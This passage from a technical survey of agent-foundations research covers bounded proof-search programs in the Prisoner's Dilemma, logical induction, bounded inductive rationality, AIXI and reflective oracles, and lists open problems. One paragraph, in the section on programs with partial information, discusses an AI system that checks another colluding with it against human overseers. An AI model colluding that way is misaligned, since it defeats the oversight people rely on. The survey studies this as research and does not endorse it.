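In the cases that remain open, a program must prove that a search fails. DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and defects if the opponent cooperates there. DupocBot(k) does not cooperate with DefectBot, because "DefectBot cooperates" is false and has no proof. DBot therefore cooperates with DupocBot(k). But DupocBot(k) cooperates with DBot only if it can prove, in at most k symbols, that its own search for a proof of at most k symbols would fail against DefectBot.

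Such proofs are not always short enough. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself, cooperate if it finds one, and defect otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so it finds none and defects. Adding a few symbols to a proof that the search fails would give a proof that the program defects, which must be longer than k symbols. The proof that the search fails must therefore be nearly k symbols long or longer.

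For DefectBot, the question reduces to the consistency of S. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if S had a proof of 0 = 1 slightly shorter than k symbols, it would also have a proof of "DefectBot cooperates" of at most k symbols. If DupocBot proved that no such proof exists, it would also prove that S has no contradiction of length up to about k.

Con(n) is the sentence "no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". S proves Con(n) for each n, since there are finitely many proofs to check. In *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), Pavel Pudlák asks how long the shortest proof of Con(n) in S must be. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák showed that it needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains that this lower bound implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because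 if S proved Con(n) for all n at once, each case would follow in about log n symbols. As for upper bounds, *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) reports that Pudlák found proofs of polynomial length for a large class of natural theories.

These bounds do not determine the outcome of the game. DupocBot can only find proofs of up to k symbols, so it would miss a proof of 2k symbols just as it would miss one of k³. Duclaux and colleagues first assume that the proof does not fit within this limit, so DupocBot defects against DBot. They then repeat their analysis on the opposite assumption, which gives mutual cooperation.

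PrudentBot has the same difficulty. Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for bounded programs with the right parameters. Duclaux and colleagues built a PrudentBot with a budget of k for both of its tests. It cooperates with itself only if the proof of failure fits within k. A larger budget for the test against DefectBot might restore cooperation, because Pudlák's polynomial bound would then be useful.

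### How much budget Löb's theorem needs

The problem Sol was checking is now MAIS-01 in Levine's collection. The task is to determine how long a proof of P must be, given a proof of □P → P. Levine wants a polynomial upper bound on this length for a standard proof system, with explicit constants.

A polynomial bound looks provable for the system of Duclaux and colleagues. In the usual proof of Löb's theorem, the step that adds the most length goes from a proof of the self-referential sentence L to a proof that L has a proof. Their theorem bounds the length of that step by a polynomial of degree 16. This would not settle whether a quadratic bound holds, and the constants would still need to be worked out.

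The constants matter because the number of strings to check grows exponentially with k. If we know only that two programs cooperate above some unknown threshold, we don't know whether any computer could run them with k that large. Levine therefore asks for an explicit k̂ above which two copies of the bounded FairBot cooperate. Levine suggests first choosing a weak proof system and two specific programs, running the search, and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. The next question is whether this k grows polynomially with the length of the programs.

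### Simulation instead of proof

A program can also run its opponent's code and respond to what happens. If two programs both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, without end. The usual solution is for a program to have a small probability ε of acting without simulating.

Suppose a program cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise simulates how the opponent plays against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends when one cooperates outright, and every program above it copies that move. With ε = 0.01, the chain has about 100 levels on average. A player who instead submits DefectBot, which always defects, earns 3ε on average, or 0.03, compared with 2 for cooperating.

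These programs need no proof system or proof budget, but they are slightly exploitable because they cooperate with DefectBot with probability ε. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) determines which equilibria programs of this kind can reach. Levine reports that proponents consider simulation more robust than the Löbian approach. Critch and colleagues reply that proof search can be more efficient if it first tries the hypotheses that would cut short the circular reasoning.

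### Programs with partial information

Real AI systems rarely have each other's full code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. A player has *undetectable deviations* if they can always switch to a program that plays an action of their choice and looks the same to the opponent.

If both players have undetectable deviations, program equilibria without randomisation have exactly the same outcomes as the original game's pure Nash equilibria. If a player's program is not playing a best reply to the opponent's action, the player can switch to a program that does and looks the same to the opponent's program. The opponent's program then receives the same input and takes the same action, so the player gains by switching. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is therefore the only such equilibrium outcome.

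Some safety methods use one AI system to check another, and cooperation between the two can amount to collusion against the people overseeing them. In experiments with eight programs, cooperation appeared suddenly as information increased. At one setting, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 48%. The exact threshold depends on the signals and on how cautious the programs are, so it is weak evidence about real systems, but the theorem does not depend on the choice of programs.

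### Open questions

- Is there a constant c such that, for every large n, the system of Duclaux and colleagues proves Con(n) in at most n + c(log n)² symbols? This is ready as stated. If every large n needs more than that, whatever c is, then DupocBot(k) defects against DBot for all large k.
- What does CupodBot(k) do against CIMCIC(k), which cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, so does my opponent"? Duclaux and colleagues reduce this to three cases: both cooperate, both defect, or only CupodBot cooperates. Whether any one of them holds for all large k is ready as stated.
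- Does DupocBot still defect, and CupodBot still cooperate, in a proof system that refers to programs by ordinary code numbers? This is ready after a choice of coding.
- What is the least overhead in MAIS-01? This is ready after a choice of proof system, coding and a specific formula to prove or refute. The question about an explicit k̂ needs the same choices, with a number in place of the formula.
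- Does a bounded PrudentBot cooperate with itself if its test against DefectBot has a larger budget? This is ready after a choice of that budget, for example k² or k²⁰.
- Does giving programs more information always preserve the outcomes they could already reach in equilibrium? Duclaux and colleagues leave this open. It is ready after a choice of what counts as more information.
- Which program is the best one to submit? This is not yet a statement. Barasz and colleagues describe several obstacles to defining optimality for programs like FairBot in a way that is neither trivial nor impossible to satisfy.

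## Logical induction: probabilities for unproved statements

DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. Levine notes that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need an intermediate degree of confidence that the opponent will cooperate while it continues to search for a proof.

### Uncertainty about logic

Suppose you have not computed the 87,653rd decimal digit of π, and somebody asks how likely it is to be a 7. A sensible answer is 10%, but this violates the rules of probability, which require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact is a theorem, and 1 + 1 = 2 implies every theorem, so the probability would have to be 1. If the digit is not a 7, the probability would have to be 0. You would therefore need to know the digit already to follow the rules.

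Uncertainty about the digit is *logical uncertainty*, because more thinking is enough to resolve it, without an observation such as looking at a tossed coin. One could suspend the rule about implications until the implication is proved, but one would still need a way to choose a probability in the meantime. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as market prices and requires that no fast trading strategy can make unlimited money from them.

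### The criterion

The definition has four ingredients.

- A *deductive process* is a program that outputs a growing finite set of sentences, Dₙ on day n. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) with a proof of at most n characters.
- A *market* is a program that gives each sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 on each day n. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false.
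- A *trader* is a program that produces, in time polynomial in n, a formula for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell on day n. The formula can use all prices up to and including that day's, but it must be continuous in them.
- A *plausible world* on day n is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that makes everything in Dₙ true and respects "and", "or" and "not".

A trader's cash and shares have a definite net worth in each plausible world. The trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A *logical inductor* is a market that no trader of this kind exploits.

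For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day, and the sentence enters the deductive process on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. By day 9 it has paid $4.50, all of which it loses in any plausible world where the sentence is false. On day 10 no such world remains. The trader now has ten shares, which cost $5 and are worth $10, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that. Its losses never exceed $4.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

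Traders can also profit without any view on which sentences are true. If shares of φ and "not φ" cost 40 cents each, a trader can buy one of each for 80 cents, and the pair is worth $1 in every plausible world.

The continuity requirement prevents a trader from using a self-referential sentence to guarantee a profit at every price. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other, it would profit whatever the price was. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must have a price at which it does neither.

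### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process by constructing one. On day n, the algorithm does the following:

1. It lists traders by going through all pairs of a program and a polynomial. It runs each program for at most the number of steps that the polynomial allows. A program that has not produced a valid strategy by then trades nothing. Only the first n traders take part.
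2. It caps their budgets. For each trader k and each budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it scales down the trades so that the trader cannot lose more than b dollars in any plausible world.
3. It adds all of these up, with weight 2^(−k−b), to make one combined trader. The weighted budgets sum to $2, so the combined trader never loses more than that. If any single trader exploits the market, the combined trader does too.
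4. It looks for prices that the combined trader cannot profit from. Take any list of prices, raise each one by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, lower it by the number it would sell, and cut the result off at 0 and 1. This map is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined trader buys only sentences that already cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it cannot gain in any world.
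5. The fixed point may not consist of rational numbers. The algorithm therefore searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

Over all days the combined trader gains less than $1. It does not exploit the market, so no trader does.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal" but do not specify it, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. Directly checking a single list of prices for m sentences means going through up to 2^m worlds.

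No logical inductor over PA can compute its prices in polynomial time. If one could, a trader could compute the price of χₙ in advance and order a fixed number of shares, which satisfies the continuity requirement. It would buy if the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, making at least 50 cents each time. To limit its risk, it would wait for each bet to settle before making the next.

### What follows from the criterion

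The main properties all have similar proofs: if the property failed, some trader could exploit the market.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, making more than 20 cents each time.

The limits are also coherent, meaning they form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the theory. The price of a theorem tends to 1 because of traders like the one that bought "1 + 1 = 2", and the price of a disprovable sentence tends to 0. If φ and ψ cannot both be true, the limit for "φ or ψ" is the sum of their limits, since otherwise a trader could profit by buying the cheaper side and selling the other. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that these conditions are sufficient for coherence.

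If a program can write down a sequence of theorems φₙ in polynomial time, then Pₙ(φₙ), a logical inductor's price for φₙ on day n, tends to 1, however long the proofs are. This is stronger than requiring the price of each fixed theorem to tend to 1, which a program can achieve by pricing everything at 0 and changing a price to 1 when it finds a proof. For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this in general. Let φₙ be the claim that its output on input n is one of these. Running the program on input n proves φₙ, but this may not finish until long after day n. Pₙ(φₙ) still tends to 1, because if it fell below 1 − ε infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at that price, wait for the proof and make a profit of at least ε.

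The price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10% for digits of π that are too distant to compute by day n, if no trader can pick out a subsequence in which the frequency of 7s differs from 10%.

Calibration is guaranteed only if the proportion of true sentences converges. Among sentences priced at about 80% on their day, that proportion can only converge to about 80%, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying all of them or selling all of them. But it may not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where one unpredictable digit of π decides the truth of a whole block. The right price for each sentence is 50%, but the proportion of true sentences so far rises above half after a long block of truths and falls below half after a longer block of falsehoods.

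If the theory does not disprove a sentence, the sentence's limiting price is above 0. This property is called non-dogmatism. If the price tended to 0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on, without ever spending more than $1. There would always be a plausible world in which the sentence was true and each share was worth $1. Non-dogmatism implies that a logical inductor over PA never becomes certain that PA is consistent, since PA cannot prove this. For any computable function f, however, the probability it assigns on day n to "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" tends to 1.

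Finally, logical inductors have a property called self-trust. Roughly, the probability of φ today, given that its price will exceed p on some later day, is at least p. If it were lower, a trader could buy φ today on that condition and sell it later for more than p.

This looks close to "whatever I will come to believe is true", which Löb's theorem rules out for proofs. It avoids paradox because the condition takes effect gradually as the later price rises past p. If the condition switched on abruptly at p, the claim would be false, because χₙ is certainly false given that its price on day n will be at least 50 cents. The price of χₙ on day n tends to 50 cents and is so close to it that no trader can predict which side it will fall on.

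### No guarantee for any particular day

All of these properties concern the limit. If somebody replaced the first billion days of prices with nonsense, the market would still be a logical inductor.

No program can calculate how long to wait, either. Suppose a computable function gave, for each theorem φ and each ε > 0, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. Then a program could decide whether any given sentence has a proof in PA. It would search for a proof and, at the same time, for an ε and a day after the corresponding deadline on which the price was below 1 − ε. If the sentence has no proof, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds for a small enough ε. No program can decide provability in PA, so the function does not exist.

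The algorithm limits how much a trader can make from mistakes in the prices. The combined trader gains less than $1, and the other traders cost it at most $2, so trader k with budget b can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. This bound does not give a date by which the mistakes stop.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists two related gaps in the theory, which puts no upper bound on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task needs. In *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016), Critch asked how to manage beliefs and decisions on fixed hardware with 1 GB of memory, a 1 GHz processor and 1 TB of disk. He wants a procedure that people can prove theorems about, and rules out using a much larger computer to find the best program for the small one.

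### Decisions and the actions nobody takes

The obvious way to make decisions with a logical inductor is to estimate the reward given each action and take the action with the highest estimate. Calculating the estimate for an action b involves dividing by the probability of b. If the agent never takes b, that probability tends to 0, and traders can win or lose very little by betting on what b would lead to. A wrong estimate can therefore persist indefinitely, and it may be the reason the agent never takes b. Garrabrant described this obstacle in 2017. An agent can avoid it by sometimes acting at random, but then it has to take some actions it considers worse.

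Mathematics has the same problem with statements that turn out to be false. In 1993 a mathematician could say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, for instance that some elliptic curves are not modular. Once Andrew Wiles completed his proof, any statement could be derived from the assumption that the theorem is false. A logical inductor may give sensible conditional probabilities before a proof is found, but no theorem guarantees that it will.

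It is also unclear what an agent should treat as depending on its choice. Critch illustrates this with a program version of Newcomb's problem. The game searches for a proof, up to some length, that the agent outputs 1. It sets A to $1,000,000 if it finds one and to $0 otherwise. An agent that outputs 1 receives A, and an agent that outputs 2 receives A + $1,000. An agent that treats A as fixed outputs 2 and gets $1,000. An agent that treats the result of the proof search as under its control outputs 1 and gets $1,000,000, if the search is long enough. A general rule has to say which computations an agent controls, and Critch suspects that control is a matter of degree.

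### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid assigning any value to untaken actions. In their motivating example, an agent chooses between two options. The first pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical facts and always took the better option could not exist, because whichever option it chose, the other would pay more.

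In their theory an agent faces a sequence of decisions. Each time it chooses an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* recommends an option and promises a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* (BRIA) meets two conditions:

- In the limit, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It tests the hypothesis by following its recommendations on some occasions, and adds up the reward minus the promise. On the occasions when it rejects the hypothesis, this total must tend to minus infinity.

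In the example, consider the hypothesis "take the first option and expect 1/2". The first option always gives the promised reward, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 1/2, and by the first condition its average reward in the limit is also at least 1/2. The second option gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must choose the first almost always. The argument never uses the reward the second option would have given if the agent had taken it. A standard regret bound would use that reward, and no deterministic agent could meet such a bound here.

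To build a BRIA, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction before every decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The winner makes the choice, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(ni²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances sum to infinity over time, so none is shut out permanently, but the total allowance given to all hypotheses per round tends to 0.

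If the hypotheses run in time O(g(t)), the agent in this construction takes longer by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Outside trivial cases, the agent cannot be as fast as the hypotheses. If it were, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, always recommend a different one and promise a higher reward, and the agent could never test it.

Some pairs of BRIAs learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each agent cares only about the current round. More generally, for almost any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves, some pair of BRIAs converges to it or close to it. The theorem shows only that such pairs exist, so the theory is little help in predicting what two given agents will do. Its guarantees, like those of logical induction, also hold only in the limit.

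### Open questions

- How does a logical inductor's running time trade off against its speed of convergence? Garrabrant and colleagues raise this in general terms. One exact version considers only traders that run in at most n² steps, and asks whether some market that none of them exploits can price any sentence of up to n symbols on day n in time polynomial in n. This is ready after a choice of machine model and deductive process.
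- Can one build a BRIA from a logical inductor and random choices? Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one can. It is ready after a choice of how the agent turns prices and random bits into decisions and estimates.
- When BRIAs play a game repeatedly, do the frequencies of their moves converge to a Nash equilibrium, or to a correlated equilibrium, in which the players may coordinate through a shared signal? For BRIAs in general the answer is no, since some pairs almost always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The question is ready after a choice of a narrower class, such as agents built by the auction with a fixed list of hypotheses and fixed allowances.
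- Can a stronger version of the BRIA criterion also imply coherent probabilities? This is not yet a statement, because nobody has fixed which coherence properties it should imply or how they apply to estimates of reward.
- Does a logical inductor give reasonable answers about what would follow from a false statement before anyone disproves it? This is not yet a statement, because "reasonable" has no definition here.
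- Which computations does an agent control? This is not yet a statement. A definition of control is what Critch is asking for.
- What is the best way to reason on fixed hardware, and how should a reasoner direct its effort towards one chosen sentence? Neither is yet a statement, because both need a standard of good performance at finite times.

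## Universal agents, reflective oracles and the grain of truth

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, but an agent also has to predict its observations and choose actions. Solomonoff's prior is a predictor that learns every computable pattern, and AIXI is an agent built on it. Neither is computable, so when two AIXI agents interact, each is outside the class of environments the other considers.

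### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output of a universal computer, one that can run any program, starts with the string x when fair coin flips supply the program. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) writes M(x) as the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output starts with x, where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Short programs are more likely to come up by chance, so M favours simple strings. Given x, M assigns probability M(xb)/M(x) to the next bit being b.

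Suppose a program of k bits outputs an infinite sequence. The coin flips produce that program with probability 2^(−k), so M assigns at least that probability to every initial stretch of the sequence. Let p be the probability M gives to a correct bit after seeing the bits before it. The product of these probabilities never falls below 2^(−k). Since 1 − p ≤ −ln p, the values of 1 − p add up to at most k ln 2, or about 0.7k, over the whole sequence. Solomonoff proved a similar bound for sequences generated by a computable random process.

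No computable predictor can do this. For any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence by always choosing the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. M's predictions are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can output a series of estimates that converges to the right value. Nobody can tell from the estimates how close they are.

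M also depends on the choice of universal computer. For prediction this matters little, because switching computers adds only a constant to k.

### AIXI

AIXI treats each program q as a possible environment that turns actions into observations and rewards. At each step it does the following:

1. It keeps every program that, given the actions so far, outputs exactly the observations and rewards so far. Each has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)).
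2. For every plan of action up to a final step m, it averages the total future reward over these programs. A plan can respond to later observations.
3. It takes the first action of the best plan.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not even limit-computable. This is partly because, when two actions have exactly the same value, the one that looks better can keep changing as the estimates improve. A version of AIXI that accepts any action whose value is within ε of the best is limit-computable.

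The choice of universal computer matters far more for AIXI than for prediction. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter start from any universal mixture ξ and any computable policy, such as "always press the red button". They define an environment ν that behaves like ξ while the agent presses red, and gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. They then mix ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε, which gives another universal mixture. If rewards are scaled so that the best possible value is 1, any other action is worth less than ε. The agent therefore presses red as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. It cannot correct this behavior through experience, because ν and ξ make the same predictions while it presses red.

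Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They also show that for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is optimal under some universal mixture. A theorem about AIXI's behavior therefore has to include the choice of universal computer.

A policy is *asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments if, in every environment of the class, the gap between the best value obtainable from the current history and the value the policy obtains tends to zero. AIXI also fails this test, because it may permanently avoid an action it considers dangerous. The test is weaker than it sounds because it compares a policy only with what is still achievable. In the example of the locked doors, a robot in the wrong room passes because it does as well as anyone could from there.

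### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than ε by switching strategies. This holds if each player's prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

The other players are also Bayesian, so the set of strategies that the players consider must contain the best replies to beliefs about that same set. Some small sets have this property. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one such set consists of all strategies that cooperate until some round t, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the set loses this property if we add tit-for-tat, which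 copies the opponent's last move. The set of all computable strategies also lacks the property, because a Bayesian who considers all of them is not computable.

Matching pennies shows the difficulty. Two players each choose heads or tails. Matcher wins 1 if the choices match, and Mismatcher wins 1 if they differ. If each player predicts the other by running the other's program, neither finishes. Cutting the simulation short with a fixed guess does not help, because if Matcher reliably plays heads, Mismatcher plays tails, and Matcher should have played tails. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads with probability 1/2. But a Bayesian player has no reason to randomise unless heads and tails have exactly the same expected value.

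### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed a way out in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). An oracle is a device that programs can consult. Here a query consists of a program T that can flip coins, an input x and a rational number p, and T may itself consult the oracle. The oracle is *reflective* if it meets two conditions:

- If T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
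- If T outputs 0 on x with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers 0.

In the remaining cases, the oracle can answer at random, with any probability. These include every case where the probability of a 1 is exactly p, and some cases where T might not halt.

Without random answers, a program could produce a contradiction by querying the oracle about whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 and then doing the opposite. If the oracle answers 1 to this query with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r > 1/2, then 1 − r < 1/2, so the oracle must always answer 0, which makes r = 0. If r < 1/2, the oracle must always answer 1, which makes r = 1. Both cases are contradictory, so r must be 1/2.

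To prove that such an oracle exists for all programs at once, start with a guess. It gives a probability e(T) that each program T outputs 1, and a probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query. (Here T includes its input and its current state.) Then update the guess:

1. The new answer to "is T's probability above p?" is 1 if e(T) > p, 0 if e(T) < p, and any mixture of the two if they are equal.
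2. If T is about to output a bit, the new e(T) is that bit. If T takes an ordinary step, it is the old e of the state that follows. If T flips a coin or consults the oracle, it is the average over the states that may follow.

The set of permitted updates for each guess is never empty and is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The set also varies continuously enough with the guess for Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to apply, so some guess is a permitted update of itself. That guess is a reflective oracle. If the oracle could not randomise, the only permitted answers in the case of equality would be 0 and 1. That set is not convex, so the proof would fail.

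In matching pennies, let Matcher play heads with probability a and Mismatcher with probability b. Each player asks the oracle which side is worth more to it. For Matcher, heads is worth b and tails is worth 1 − b. If b > 1/2, the oracle answers heads, so a = 1. Tails is then better for Mismatcher, so b = 0, which contradicts b > 1/2. A similar contradiction rules out b < 1/2. So b = 1/2, which means Mismatcher is randomising and must also be indifferent, and this requires a = 1/2. The players randomise because the oracle answers at random when both sides are worth the same.

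Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm searches a tree whose k-th level contains approximate answers to the first k queries, given as multiples of 2^(−k). It checks in finite time whether the k answers are consistent so far and backtracks when they are not. Each level has finitely many options, so its answers eventually stop changing.

### The solution and the role of Thompson sampling

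Let the class of environments consist of everything a program can compute with a fixed reflective oracle O. When a program sometimes fails to halt, O assigns the missing probability to one of the outputs. Leike and colleagues prove that the class contains a Bayesian mixture over its own members and that, for each environment in the class, a program with access to O can follow an optimal policy. The program chooses between two actions by querying O for the one with the higher value, as in matching pennies. An environment containing Bayesian agents with a prior over the class is therefore also in the class, which solves the grain of truth problem.

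This does not guarantee good play if the agents don't know the game. In matching pennies, for example, suppose the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other player always plays heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the other player wins a third, although each could win every round by predicting the other. With suitable dogmatic priors, both strategies are Bayes-optimal, because each player expects a deviation to lead to zero reward forever.

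Thompson sampling avoids this. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment long enough to cover most of the remaining discounted reward, and then draws again. The random draws make it explore enough to be asymptotically optimal. If every player does this, then for every ε > 0 the probability that a given player's policy is within ε of the best reply tends to 1. The result covers every computable game, including games the players don't know, and the policies are limit-computable. The guarantee still has the weakness of asymptotic optimality described above, because a player can trap itself in a bad state while exploring.

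### Extending the solution

Leike and colleagues (2016) thought that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem for known games followed immediately from their work. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2016 paper neither proved this nor constructed the class of strategies it requires. They construct the class, give the proof, extend the oracle to more than two actions, and show that the players need not know that the others are Bayesian.

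They also explain why earlier impossibility results do not apply. John Nachbar's theorem assumes that for every randomised strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions the randomised one is reasonably likely to take. The reflective class violates this assumption because it contains a strategy that queries the oracle at step t about what the t-th program would do, then does the opposite. Dean Foster and Peyton Young add a small random real number to each payoff, so exact ties almost never occur and nobody randomises. The reflective class is countable, so it cannot accommodate arbitrary real perturbations.

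The most doubtful assumption is that all players consult the same oracle. Reflective oracles differ in how they break ties and how they treat programs that don't halt, so players who share an oracle also share a convention they never had to learn. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify, except perhaps for members of one culture or parts of one mind.

### Agents that predict themselves

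AIXI predicts its observations but not its own actions. *Self-AIXI*, a 2023 variant, predicts both. Instead of planning, it estimates the value of an action by assuming that it will later act as it predicts. The original analysis assumed that the agent's policy was among those it considered. Wyeth and colleagues prove that reflective oracles make this possible.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further by giving the agent beliefs about whole universes that include the agent. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the same code can describe both. Under a prior that favours short descriptions, the agent's own action is therefore evidence about what similar agents will do. Such an agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma without reading the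 copy's code, whereas FairBot would have to read it.

With a grain of truth, which reflective oracles again provide, these agents converge to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each plays a best reply according to its own beliefs. This is weaker than it may appear, because an agent's beliefs about the consequences of actions it never takes need not be accurate. Predicting its own actions is also not enough to make AIXI a good model of an agent inside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that commonly alleged failures occur in a variant that predicts actions and observations together.

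### Hutter's list after seventeen years

Hutter's 2009 list has about thirty problems. He ranked the grain of truth problem as the most important and thought a satisfactory solution should be worth a Nobel prize or Turing award. The problem has been solved for agents that share an oracle.

Another problem was whether Solomonoff's prior M learns to predict the even-numbered bits of a sequence when each repeats the bit before it but the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that M can fail. Some programs stop producing output, so M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x), and the predicted probabilities for the next bit can sum to less than 1. Normalising them to sum to 1 makes the predictions converge to the correct even bits.

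Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) show in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* that the total error on the even bits can be infinite but grows slowly. Over the first N bits it is at most of order (log N)²(log log N)², and for some sequences it is at least of order log N / log log N for infinitely many N. The sum of the squared errors is always finite, and their bound on it is exponential in the length of the program that describes the pattern. They prove a polynomial bound for learning a yes-or-no classification rule that runs within a fixed time limit.

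With a reflective oracle, the total error is finite. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) compares the universal predictor with a hypothesis that copies the previous bit at even positions and uses the universal predictor's own forecasts at odd ones. This hypothesis belongs to the reflective class, so the predictor gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The two make identical forecasts at odd positions, so these cancel, leaving a bound on the errors at even positions that is linear in the length of the pattern's description. Kusum extends the method to patterns that only restrict probabilities to a range, which is one way to learn about an environment too complex for any hypothesis class.

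Hutter also asked whether normalised M sometimes makes poor predictions at times t that have a short description. He had a lower bound of 2^(−K(t)) on the probability that M gives to the wrong bit, where K(t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs t, and he conjectured a similar bound after normalisation. The conjecture follows directly from the original bound, because normalising replaces the denominator M(x) with M(x0) + M(x1), which is no larger, and so cannot lower the probability of the wrong bit.

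The dogmatic prior settles two more problems. It shows that AIXI depends substantially on the choice of universal computer, contrary to what Hutter expected. Hutter also asked whether AIXI predicts sequences as well as M does when it earns a reward for each correct guess. With a badly chosen computer it does not, because an agent with the dogma "always guess 0" can keep guessing 0 while earning only half the rewards on a sequence that M learns to predict perfectly.

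### Open questions

- For patterns of the kind Bauwens and Kuznetsov study, is the sum of squared errors bounded by a polynomial in the length of the pattern's program? This is ready as stated.
- Suppose each even bit repeats the previous bit with probability 3/4, and the odd bits are arbitrary. Do normalised M's forecasts for the even bits converge to these odds with probability 1, for every universal computer? This is ready as stated. Kusum's theorem covers only the reflective predictor.
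- Is any measure computable with every reflective oracle but not computable without one? Wyeth and colleagues ask this, and it is ready as stated. The answer is probably no. If an oracle breaks the definition, a finite computation can reveal it, and for sets of this kind Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare showed that whatever every member can compute is computable outright.
- How far from computable is AIXI? *open problems in aixi agent foundations*, a later list, asks for its exact level in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks functions by how many nested halting oracles they need. This is ready after a choice of time horizon and of how to value programs that stop producing output.
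- Does every limit-computable solution to the grain of truth problem that covers all computable measures come from a reflective oracle? The same list poses this. It is ready after a choice of what "come from" means.
- Do Bayesian players converge to an equilibrium if each has a different reflective oracle? This is ready after a choice of how the oracles may differ.
- How quickly does AIXI learn in restricted classes of environments, and how does it compare there with standard reinforcement learning algorithms? This is ready after a choice of class, universal computer and measure of performance.
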